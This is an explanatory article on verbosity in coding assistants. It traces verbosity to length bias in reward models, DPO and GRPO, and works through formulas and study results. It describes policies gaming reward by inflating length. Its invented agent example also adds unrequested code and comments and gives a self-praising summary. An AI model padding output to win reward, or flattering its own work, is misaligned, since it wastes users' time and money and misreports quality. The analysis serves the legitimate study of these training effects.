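# Verbosity and over-explanation in coding assistants: causes in training, measurements and remedies

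## What counts as verbosity in a coding assistant

A coding assistant is a language model that helps people write software. Some assistants answer questions in a chat window. Others, known as coding agents, read and edit files and run commands over many steps to complete a programming task, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Both kinds often write more than their users need, including long answers, comments that repeat the code in English, progress reports, closing summaries and unnecessary code. The excess takes time to read, and it costs money because providers usually charge by the token, the unit of text a language model reads and writes, which is often a piece of a word.

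Research on the causes of verbosity has mostly studied general chat models, while studies of coding agents have mostly described their output without explaining what causes it.

### One bug fix, written twice

Here is an invented example. A function works out how many pages a list of items will fill:

```python
def page_count(items, per_page):
    return len(items) // per_page
```

With 45 items and 20 to a page it returns 2, and the last five items have no page to appear on. A developer asks a coding agent to fix it. In the short form of the fix, the agent writes two lines, an import and a new return statement:

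```diff
+import math

 def page_count(items, per_page):
-    return len(items) // per_page
+    return math.ceil(len(items) / per_page)
```

Its message to the developer is one sentence: "The division rounded down, so a partly full last page went uncounted."

In the long form the agent announces its steps. Before opening the file it writes, "I'll start by looking at the pagination code to understand how it works." Then, "I found the problem! Now I'll update the function to round up." And after the edit, "The fix is in place. Let me double-check that everything looks right." The file now reads:

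```python
import math

def _ceiling_divide(numerator, denominator):
    """Divide numerator by denominator and round the result up."""
    # Round the result of the division up
    return math.ceil(numerator / denominator)

def page_count(items, per_page):
    # Get the number of items
    item_count = len(items)
    # Divide the items by the page size, rounding up
    return _ceiling_divide(item_count, per_page)
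```

A closing summary follows:

> I've fixed the pagination bug. Here is what I changed: I added a helper function that divides two numbers and rounds up, I updated `page_count` to use the new helper, and I added comments so that the code is easy to follow. The function now returns the correct number of pages, including a last page that is only partly full. The solution is clean, readable and easy to maintain. Let me know if you would like me to add tests or handle other edge cases!

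The two versions of the function behave identically. Leaving out blank lines and the unchanged first line of `page_count`, the counts are:

| Where the text or code appears | Short form | Long form |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer in the chat | 12 words | 85 words |
| Messages between steps | none | 37 words |
| Comments and docstrings | none | 4 lines, 30 words |
| Executable code | 2 lines | 5 lines |

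The short form uses 12 words of English and adds two lines to the file, while the long form uses 152 words and adds nine lines. The long form still omits the fact that the old division rounded down.

### Where the excess appears

The rows of the table are worth keeping separate because a rule that reduces one kind of verbosity can leave the others unchanged. Developers of coding agents already treat them separately. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agents, including their system prompts, the standing instructions a product gives the model before the user's request. Nine of the prompts contain explicit rules on verbosity. One version of Claude Code's prompt allows fewer than 25 words between tool calls (single actions such as running a command or editing a file) and at most 100 in the final summary, though Anthropic applies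 these limits only in internal builds. Six of the agents have a different kind of rule, against adding features, refactoring or files beyond what the user requested. Such prompts are good evidence of the problems developers have seen or fear, but not of how often those problems occur.

Surplus comments and surplus code need different tests, because deleting a comment cannot break the program. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) compares an agent's patch, the set of changes it makes to a codebase, with a "gold" patch, the reference solution. It has one label for added comments and documentation, and another for code that makes the same fix in more lines than it needs. The three comments and the docstring (a description placed inside a function) would fall under the first label, and the helper function and the `item_count` variable under the second. A weakness of this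 method is that it counts a useful comment as excess if the writer of the gold patch happened to leave it out. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) avoids this problem by naming kinds of redundant comment, including section banners, paraphrases of the line below, and long docstrings on private helper functions.

The invented fix stops before three other places where text piles up.

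An agent may repeat its summary in the commit message, which stays in the project's history with the change, and again in the pull request description, which colleagues read when they review it. It may also create documents that nobody requested. Claude Code's system prompt used to forbid "planning, decision, or analysis documents" unless the user asked for them, according to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026).

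Verbosity can also occur in hidden reasoning, the text a model generates before its answer, which the product may not show. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) collects examples from recorded reasoning, including solutions that a model works out and then drops, and repeated checks of a fact it had already settled. In one trace, DeepSeek-V4-Pro drafts a counter using a particular Go data type, finds the type awkward and reconsiders. That trace came from a test condition named for multiple approaches, so the prompt probably contributed to this behavior. Excess is harder to establish in reasoning than in a code comment, since an abandoned attempt may have led the model to a better one.

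### Why length alone does not show it

Unwanted verbosity is text or code that someone could remove without making the reader's task harder or the program worse. It is only indirectly related to length, because a reader may need all of a 400-word answer but none of a nine-word comment.

Studies of verbosity in chat models have used narrower definitions. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, call a response verbose if fewer tokens could carry the same meaning. They asked 14 models questions with very short correct answers, told them to be as concise as possible, and counted any response of more than three tokens as verbose. They then read verbose responses that were not fully correct and found five patterns: repeating the question, listing several candidate answers, ambiguity, needless detail and needless formatting. The three-token cutoff works because the correct answers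 were so short, and it would be useless for measuring verbosity in a bug fix.

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) introduces YapBench, a benchmark that pairs each of 304 prompts with a "minimal sufficient answer", the shortest reply that is still correct and clear. It scores models by how many characters they write beyond that baseline. Of the prompts, 118 ask for one line of code or a single command. The baseline for counting the lines in a file is `wc -l file.txt`, which has 14 characters, so a 300-character reply would score 286. Even among the ten least verbose of the 76 models tested, the median excess on these coding prompts ranged from 1.5 to 155 characters. The score excludes hidden reasoning when a provider reports it separately.

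The two definitions differ on whether extra facts are excess. When asked for the largest planet, several models in YapBench answered Jupiter and added its diameter. Cutting the diameter would change the meaning of the reply, so it is not excess under Zhang and colleagues' general definition, but it is under YapBench's. YapBench's definition seems right for someone who wanted only the name. However, it works only because the benchmark uses questions on which people agree that a short reply is enough, and most programming tasks have no such agreed minimum.

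Removable text is also hard to find automatically. *Beyond Truncation* (2026) tested ways of shortening a model's output during generation and found that most did no better than cutting the text off at the same length. The one method that did better withheld passages that repeated what the reader had already seen. But when applied at scale, most of its first version's removals did harm, and a stricter version still got about one in ten wrong.

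What can be cut also depends on the reader. A beginner who doesn't know `math.ceil` may want a comment about rounding up, while an experienced Python programmer gets the same information from the code. In *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (Figl, Kirchner and colleagues, 2025), 91 people rated code snippets in a mock-up of that question-and-answer site for programmers. On a seven-point scale, novices gave code with block comments (whole lines of explanation above the code) an average of 5.60 and bare code 4.07. People with at least two years of programming experience also preferred comments, but by a smaller margin, 5.48 to 4.39. Some of the comments only restated the code, such as a note that it was now time to select a random number, directly above the line that selected one. The ratings measure perceived helpfulness, which may differ from understanding,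 and the setting was unfamiliar code on a help site, where explanation is most useful. Students showed a similar preference in *Comparing Code Explanations Created by Students and Large Language Models* (2023). They did not agree on an ideal length for an explanation, but tended to rate short ones lower even when they were to the point.

A maintainer who changes the function a year later needs different information. If another part of the program repeats the page calculation, the nine-word comment "The invoice exporter repeats this formula; change both together" is more useful than all 30 words of comment in the long form, because the maintainer couldn't learn this from the function. The same seems to hold when the reader is a language model. In small tests with hand-written codebases, *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) found that descriptions helped an agent when they stated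 a requirement the code did not show, but made no difference when they restated readable code, even for a real source file of 423 lines.

Anthropic had the same difficulty with fixed rules. In Claude Code's old prompt, it told the model to write no comments by default and never more than one short line. This was wrong for some users, who had their own preferences or whose very complex code needed longer comments. For newer models, Anthropic replaced the rule with an instruction to match the comment density of the surrounding code.

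### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages, and each stage rewards something different. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, much of it from the web, so it continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a pretrained Llama model that completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name and then continues with text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

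The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, also called instruction tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good example responses token by token. For a coding agent, the examples can be entire work sessions. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes training on recorded runs of OpenCode, an open-source agent, including edits, tool calls and test results. If such recordings contain progress notes and closing summaries, the model presumably learns to write those too.

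In the third stage, preference training, the data are preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a label for the one that a person or another model judged better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a reward model on these pairs, to give any answer a score that stands in for human judgement. It then trains the policy, the model that writes the answers, to produce answers with higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) sets out in this form:

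P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

A and B are two answers to the same prompt, and r is the reward model's score for an answer, a single number. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts z, A's score minus B's, into P, the probability that a judge picks A. P is 0.5 when the scores are equal, about 0.73 when A scores one point more than B, and about 0.88 when A scores two points more. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to both scores doesn't change P. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices judges made.

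The label doesn't record why the judge chose a response. If a judge prefers the long bug fix for its friendly summary, the reward model receives the same label as if the judge had preferred it for the helper function, so the model can end up rewarding length itself.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same preference pairs and formula to adjust the policy directly, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that DPO does this without training a separate reward model.

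The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) named. It keeps the RLHF set-up but replaces the reward model with a check, typically a test suite in the case of code. In the version *DéjàQ* (2026) describes, the reward is either 1 or 0. A common algorithm for this stage is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. This removes the need for the second network that older methods used to estimate how good an answer was likely to be.

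Actual training recipes depart from this order. According to Lambert, DeepSeek R1 went through large-scale RLVR, then another round of imitation, and finally training on a mixture of verifiable rewards and reward models. Several developers in 2026 train separate specialist models and then merge their skills into one. Trinity Large's developers used checks for tasks that allowed them and a reward model for the rest. Someone who sees only the long bug fix therefore cannot tell which stage produced it.

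Rewarding the model only for passing tests would not have discouraged the extra lines. Both versions of `page_count` pass the same tests and earn a reward of 1. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group average, so if every answer in a group passes, the reward does not favor the two-line version over the nine-line one.

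## How reward models learn to favour length

In many preference datasets the chosen answers are longer, on average, than the rejected ones. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted the words in four widely used collections, none of them specific to coding:

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Chosen answers, mean words | Rejected answers, mean words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
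| RLHFlow-Preference | mixed | 167 | 140 | 19% |
| LMSYS-Arena | chatbot users | 192 | 160 | 20% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198 | 175 | 13% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 | 239 | 36% |

Not every dataset has a large length gap between chosen and rejected answers. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyzes, chosen answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. Even where people prefer longer answers on average, they sometimes choose the shorter one. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test set entirely from pairs in which people rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting.

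### From labels to scores

Since the labels give no reasons, a reward model can use anything that tends to distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones, and length is among the easiest differences to detect. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for length in the internal numbers from which reward models compute their scores. They used a simple classifier, which takes one weighted sum of those numbers, to tell long-winded correct answers from concise ones. It scored 0.996 for one reward model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. After they removed the information in that sum, a new classifier scored 0.509. Recognizing that a helper function is unnecessary presumably takes much more computation than detecting length.

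To see what a preference for length does to the scores, suppose that a reward model adds up two parts:

r = q + b × (number of tokens)

Here q is the score for everything about the answer except its length, and b is the reward for each extra token. Suppose b is 0.0005 and two answers have the same q. If one is 200 tokens longer, roughly the gap between the two versions of the pagination fix, it receives 200 × 0.0005 = 0.1 more reward. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the predicted probability that a judge would pick the longer answer is sigmoid(0.1), or 52.5%. For an answer 1,000 tokens longer, the reward advantage is 0.5 and the predicted probability is 62.2%.

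A 52.5% preference would be hard to notice when checking the reward model's accuracy, but it still matters because a policy in training can gain the extra reward on every answer it writes.

The value of b comes from the labels. In this simplified model, where P is the predicted probability of the judge's actual choice, one pair changes b by an amount proportional to

(1 − P) × (tokens in the chosen answer − tokens in the rejected answer)

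At the start, when the model can't tell the answers apart, P is 0.5 for every pair, and the average push on b is half the average length difference. In LMSYS-Arena the chosen answers are 32 words longer on average, so b rises. Later, pairs the model already predicts confidently have little effect, because 1 − P is close to zero. Length therefore helps a model less if it quickly learns to recognize good content, but can keep improving its predictions if the content is hard to judge. Real reward models are neural networks with no separate b, so the formula shows the pressure on them but not the exact result.

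### Why longer answers win

Chosen answers may be longer than rejected ones because they contain more of what the reader needs, not because the judges made a mistake. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on long texts, has more short texts among its rejected answers than among its chosen ones, but it cautions against reading this as bias, since detail is important in long-form writing. A reward model can correctly learn from such data to favor length in those tasks, but it makes a mistake when it applies the same preference to a one-line bug fix.

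Judges may also favour answers that look thorough. This is hard to establish for human raters from averages, because answers that look thorough often are, but it is easier to test on an automated judge. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues made pairs of answers that were identical except that one had bold text, and GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version 89.5% of the time, with ties counted as half. The rating task may matter too. The length gap is 13% in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 gave each answer separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well it followed instructions, and 36% in AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 gave a general preference. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues suggest that the separate ratings reduced the bias, although the two datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers.

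A reward model can exaggerate a weak pattern in its training labels. If judges picked the longer answer in 56% of pairs, the model might still score the longer answer higher in nearly every pair.

Preference labels alone can't separate these explanations. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions fit the same set of comparisons, and that collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't remove the ambiguity. A function that rewards useful detail and one that rewards length can rank every pair in the data the same way. Telling them apart takes an experiment, such as changing an answer's length while keeping its correctness the same, or retraining after removing the length gap between preferred and rejected answers.

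### The early demonstration

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran experiments of this kind on three datasets with 7-billion-parameter Llama models. WebGPT contains long answers to general questions, with labels from human raters. Stack contains Stack Exchange answers to technical questions, and the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD contains conversations for which a model wrote both answers, one of them under a prompt that asked for an unhelpful reply or similar.

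| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was the chosen one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the trained reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length, among eight answers to one prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the reward gained in RLHF that length explains | 98% | 47% | 73% |

A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. WebGPT's labels favour longer answers the least, but its reward model's scores correlate the most with length. The labels prefer the longer answer about 55.7% of the time, so a model given only which answer was longer would fit them best by adding about 0.23 points to that answer's score, since sigmoid(0.23) is about 0.557. The actual reward model was only about six percentage points more accurate than always choosing the longer answer.

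The last row of the table comes from the policies that Singhal and colleagues trained on these reward models. After training, the policies wrote longer answers and earned higher rewards. To find out how much of the increase was due to length, they sorted the answers from before and after training into groups 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each group. A policy that had learned to write better answers of the same length would score higher within the groups. On WebGPT, higher scores within groups accounted for only 2% of the gain, and the rest came from a shift toward longer answers. Length accounted for a smaller share of the gain on Stack partly because answers there were already close to the length limit before training and had little room to grow.

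Longer answers can contain more information, so these percentages don't show that the extra text was padding. Sorting by length doesn't separate added information from added words.

The next test replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored content and gave the highest reward to answers of a fixed target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. Language models acting as simulated raters then compared the resulting answers with those from before training. They preferred the answers from the policy trained on length alone 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. For the policies trained on real reward models, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%. By this measure, the learned reward models did almost no better than a reward for length alone, though the simulated raters may themselves favor long answers.

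Length can't be the whole explanation even here. Singhal and colleagues drew eight answers per prompt from the untrained policy and kept the longest. These answers were longer than those of the length-trained policy, but raters preferred them only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. Training on length must have changed something else as well. The researchers hypothesise that the penalty for drifting from the starting model ruled out repetitive filler, and that the policy reached the target length by being more descriptive.

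Singhal and colleagues also tracked the margin between a reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected answers in each training pair. Most margins stayed near zero, which suggests that the models learned little from most of the data. When a model scored one answer much higher than the other, the higher-scoring answer was usually the longer one if the judge had chosen it, and nearly always the longer one if the judge had rejected it. The models seem to have learned a rule about length and applied it too widely.

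They also discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each size of length difference, then trained new reward models on the balanced data. The correlation with length fell from 0.72 to −0.13 on WebGPT and from 0.55 to −0.09 on Stack, so the imbalance in the labels seems to have been the main cause in those two datasets. On RLCD it fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Balancing also reduced accuracy, to 52.6% on WebGPT, which is close to guessing and suggests that the earlier model had learned little apart from length. On Stack's technical questions, at least in this experiment, a reward model could learn to reward something better than length. The balanced model kept 61.9% accuracy, and a policy trained with it wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, down from 203 before training. Simulated raters preferred those answers to ordinary RLHF answers 57% of the time.

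### How little biased data is enough

While Singhal and colleagues worked with biases already in the data, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues deliberately added a bias towards formatting rather than length. They started from UltraFeedback pairs and deleted every answer that contained lists or bold text. Then they added a small number of pairs in which the two answers differed only in formatting and the formatted one was marked as preferred. They trained reward models on the mixtures and tested them on 200 new pairs for each kind of formatting. These pairs also differed only in format, so an unbiased model would score the formatted answer higher about half the time.

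Without any added pairs, the reward model preferred the version with a list 51% of the time. This rose to 71.5% when list pairs made up 0.14% of the data, or about one pair in 700, and to 77.5% at 0.7%. Doubling the share to 1.4% raised it only to 79.5%. Bold text needed more data but had a larger effect. The model preferred the bold version 57.5% of the time with no added pairs, 61% at 0.14% and 88% at 0.7%.

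The added pairs were unusually easy to learn from because the answers differed only in formatting and the formatted one always won. In ordinary data, answers that differ in length also differ in content, and the longer one often loses, so the experiment doesn't imply that a 1% skew in length would have a similar effect. It does show that a developer can't rule out a bias just because only a tiny part of the data favors it. The result for lists is also somewhat relevant to coding agents, whose closing summaries are often lists.

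### Newer reward models

More recent studies disagree about how strong length bias still is, partly because they measure different things. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a standard Bradley–Terry reward model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found a correlation of 0.533 between its scores and answer length on the RM-Bench benchmark. A model they trained specifically to ignore length still had a correlation of 0.468.

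The result is puzzling because the chosen answers in the training data were, on average, about 84 tokens shorter than the rejected ones. The data came from Skywork, a developer of open reward models, and a footnote gives average lengths of 622.86 tokens for the chosen texts and 707.24 for the rejected ones. Those counts include the prompt, but both answers in a pair share the same prompt, so the difference comes from the answers. In the simplified model above, the first update would have lowered b. Li and colleagues conclude that reward models learn a "longer is better" rule under standard training even from data with no such preference.

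That may be right, but there are other possibilities. A few very long rejected answers could raise the average even if the longer answer won most of the pairs, and the footnote gives only averages. The correlation also appears to cover the whole benchmark, so it mixes answers to different prompts. Suppose one question needs a line and another needs a page, and a reward model scores every answer to the second question higher. Reward and length will then be correlated even if length doesn't affect how the model scores two answers to the same question. Bradley–Terry training doesn't prevent this, because it uses only the difference between the scores in a pair.

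Fein and colleagues measured the correlation for five reward models, on several dozen answers to each of 512 prompts. Its average size was 0.316 with all the prompts pooled, but only 0.10 among answers to the same prompt. The figure of 0.533 therefore probably overstates how much length affected the choice between competing answers. Singhal and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, so their correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 don't have this problem. Those are much higher than 0.10, which suggests that reward models have improved since 2023, although the prompts and answers were different.

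*PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic dataset for training chat models, reports that a reward model mildly favoured longer answers. The model chose among five candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The answers it chose were 7.5% longer than those it rejected, and it picked the longest candidate 30.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

Fein and colleagues also ran a more direct test that varied length while keeping correctness fixed. For each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, they collected three answers: a concise correct one (171 words on average), an incorrect one of similar length (184 words), and a version of the correct one rewritten with more explanation (477 words). They counted how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one. If length had no influence, using the longer correct answer would not change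 this rate.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

The oldest model, DeBERTa, couldn't tell correct answers from incorrect ones when they were of similar length, but it picked the correct answer 84% of the time when the correct answer was much longer. The four newer models did the reverse. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for verbose answers, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. Some penalty seems reasonable to me in principle, but only if the added text is padding, and here a language model had been told to make each solution at least two to three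 times longer.

A penalty is harder to defend when it lets a short wrong answer score higher than a long correct one, as happened in nearly half the cases with the AllenAI model.

The same four models still tended to give longer answers higher scores on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. A reward model can therefore show a positive correlation with length across a mixed benchmark and still penalize verbosity when correctness is fixed. This is another reason to treat the 0.533 figure with caution. All five models are openly available, and the results may not carry over to the private reward models that companies use to train commercial coding assistants.

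### Reward models for code

There is much less evidence on code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of model-written code, names length bias in RLHF as a plausible cause of verbose code, but notes that the work behind this idea did not study code quality directly.

Several benchmarks test reward models on code, but their available results don't isolate length. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of models that check code, uses two of them, Themis-CodeRewardBench and the code subset of RM-Bench. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can detect small differences in content and whether style misleads it. Style includes both length and formatting, so a low score on the code subset would not identify length as the cause. Themis-CodeRewardBench scores code on several criteria at once.

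*BigCodeArena* (2025) measures how often reward models agree with 4,700 human votes on coding tasks. Agreement alone can't reveal a length bias, because if people voted for longer programs that had more features, a reward model that only counted tokens would agree with them. *Conv-to-Bench* (2026) found no significant link between length and score on code tasks, but it tested LLM judges working through a checklist, which leaves less room for a general impression than a single reward score does.

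The closest evidence for coding assistants is still the Stack experiment from 2023, in which reward and length had a correlation of 0.55. The experiment used written answers to technical questions, labelled by upvotes, rather than patches to a codebase.

The math test would be fairly easy to adapt to code. An experimenter could take a correct patch, make a longer version with redundant comments or an unneeded helper function, and run the test suite to confirm that both behave the same. Comparing each version with an incorrect patch of ordinary length would show whether the additions raise or lower the reward. Testing comments and surplus code separately would show which of the two a reward model favours.

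## How training turns a small length preference into long output

With the length reward of 0.0005 per token from the example above, an answer 200 tokens longer than an otherwise equal one has a predicted 52.5% chance of winning a judge's vote. But a system that picks the higher-scoring answer will choose the longer one every time, because its score is slightly higher.

The simplest such system is best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that answer lengths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 tokens. If only length affects the score, the best of four answers is on average about 103 tokens longer than a typical answer, and the best of 16 about 177 tokens longer. Length contributes a standard deviation of only 0.05 to the score here (0.0005 × 100). If differences in content contribute a standard deviation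 ten times as large and are unrelated to length, the best of 16 is only about 18 tokens longer. How much best-of-n enlarges a length preference therefore depends on how much the score varies for reasons other than length.

### What RLHF converges to

Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged, whereas RLHF changes the probability of every answer the model could write. For a single prompt, it tries to maximise

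J(π) = Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))]

The sum runs over all possible answers y. π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model writes y, π(y) is the probability that the policy writes it, and r(y) is its reward. The subtracted part averages to β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. The divergence is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving.

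Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the policy that maximises this:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the result gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z, and substituting this into J gives J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π, π*). The policy doesn't affect β log Z, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*, so π* maximizes J.

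Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely at the start of training, but one is 200 tokens longer and scores 0.1 more. If β is 0.05, the optimal policy produces the longer answer exp(0.1/0.05) = exp(2), or about 7.4, times as often as the shorter one. Yet under the reward model, a judge would prefer the longer answer only 52.5% of the time, which is odds of about 1.105 to 1. Dividing the score difference by β raises those odds to the power 1/β, which is 20 here, and 1.105^20 is about 7.4.

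The same calculation gives the change in average length. Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by exp(0.0005/0.05) = exp(0.01), an increase of about 1%. Let L be the length, μ its mean under the starting model, σ its standard deviation, and k the 0.01 per token. Multiplying a normal distribution by exp(kL) changes the exponent to

−(L − μ)²/(2σ²) + kL = −(L − μ − kσ²)²/(2σ²) + constant

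This is another normal distribution with the same spread, but its mean is higher by kσ². With a standard deviation of 100 tokens, the mean rises by 0.01 × 100² = 100 tokens. Answers that averaged 300 tokens before training now average 400, although the reward model predicts that a judge would prefer an otherwise equal answer with 100 extra tokens only 51.2% of the time.

| β | Standard deviation of length | Growth in mean length |
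|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 tokens | 10 tokens |
| 0.1 | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
| 0.05 | 100 tokens | 100 tokens |
| 0.05 | 200 tokens | 400 tokens |

The calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum, which real runs may not do, and that the reward for an extra token is the same at any length. It also assumes that the rest of the score is unrelated to length. Answers will grow less than calculated if padding lowers the rest of the score, and more if useful detail raises it, in which case some of the added length will be useful.

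The assumption of a normal distribution also matters, because real answer lengths can't be negative and may have a long tail. Under an exponential distribution with the same standard deviation of 100 tokens, probability falls by about 1% with each extra token. The reward raises it by the same 1%, so long answers become as likely as short ones, up to the limit on output length.

Raheja and Pochhi attribute excessive length to a biased reward model combined with too weak a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the formula, the growth in length depends only on the ratio of the length term to β, the weight of that penalty, so doubling β reduces the growth as much as halving the bias. But a larger β also limits every other change the reward would produce, including the useful ones.

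### Length without a reward model

DPO skips the reward model but can still pick up a preference for length. It takes the rearranged formula for r(y) and puts it into the Bradley–Terry model. The β log Z term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)])

The quantity β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] acts as an implicit reward. A language model writes one token at a time, so the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The implicit reward therefore has one term for each token. Suppose training makes the tokens in a typical answer 1% more likely on average. With β at 0.05, each token adds about 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 to the implicit reward, which is the same length term as before. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a proof that DPO's optimisation is sensitive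 to length.

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports the main early experiments. At the time, nine of the ten leading models on a popular ranking of open models had used DPO. Park and colleagues used it to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's dialogue preferences and on summaries of Reddit posts. Chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average, well outside the usual range of the training data. Answers were longer when β was smaller, as the formula for RLHF predicts.

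In a dialogue run with β at 0.1, answers grew to almost twice the length of the starting model's within a tenth of the first pass through the data. The policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at about that point. Further training made the answers longer and moved the policy further from the starting model without raising its win rate. Park and colleagues suspect that the early gains came largely from GPT-4's bias toward longer answers.

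They also found that the implicit reward had little or no relation to length among the answers in the training data, but that length explained 30–46% of its variation among answers the trained policies wrote. They conclude that DPO exploits length outside its training data, much as RLHF does. Some of this correlation would probably appear even if training had nothing to do with length, because a policy that samples its own answers tends to choose tokens that training has made more likely, so each token tends to add a little to the implicit reward. The doubling in answer length is therefore better evidence than the correlation.

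Moving away from the starting model doesn't by itself produce longer answers. When Park and colleagues added a length penalty, some policies moved further from the starting model than ordinary DPO runs with β at 0.5 but wrote answers of about the same length. These results show that DPO can greatly enlarge a length preference. They date from early 2024 and cover only one small model and two datasets, so they don't show how large the effect is in current coding assistants.

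### Why answers grow when only a test decides

Outputs also tend to grow in RLVR, even though it has no judge whose preference for length could shape the reward. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* that the cause is different from that in RLHF, and that models trained with RLVR write unnecessarily long reasoning because it slightly raises the chance of a correct result.

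DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model without supervised fine-tuning first. The model's responses grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed that some of the growth came from a detail in GRPO.

For each answer in a group of G, GRPO converts the reward R into a number called the advantage:

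Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

It then maximises the following, apart from a rule that limits the size of each update:

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ Aᵢ × ρᵢₜ

Here |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i, and ρᵢₜ is the new probability of its token t divided by the old one. Every token in an answer has the same advantage, but GRPO divides it by the length of the answer. Suppose that two of four answers are correct. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. Leaving out the common factor of 1/G, the tokens receive these weights:

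| Answer | Length | Weight on each token |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 tokens | +0.01 |
| Correct | 1,000 tokens | +0.001 |
| Wrong | 100 tokens | −0.01 |
| Wrong | 1,000 tokens | −0.001 |

GRPO penalizes each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer a tenth as much as each token of a 100-token wrong answer. It therefore suppresses short wrong answers more strongly than long ones, but it also reinforces short correct answers more.

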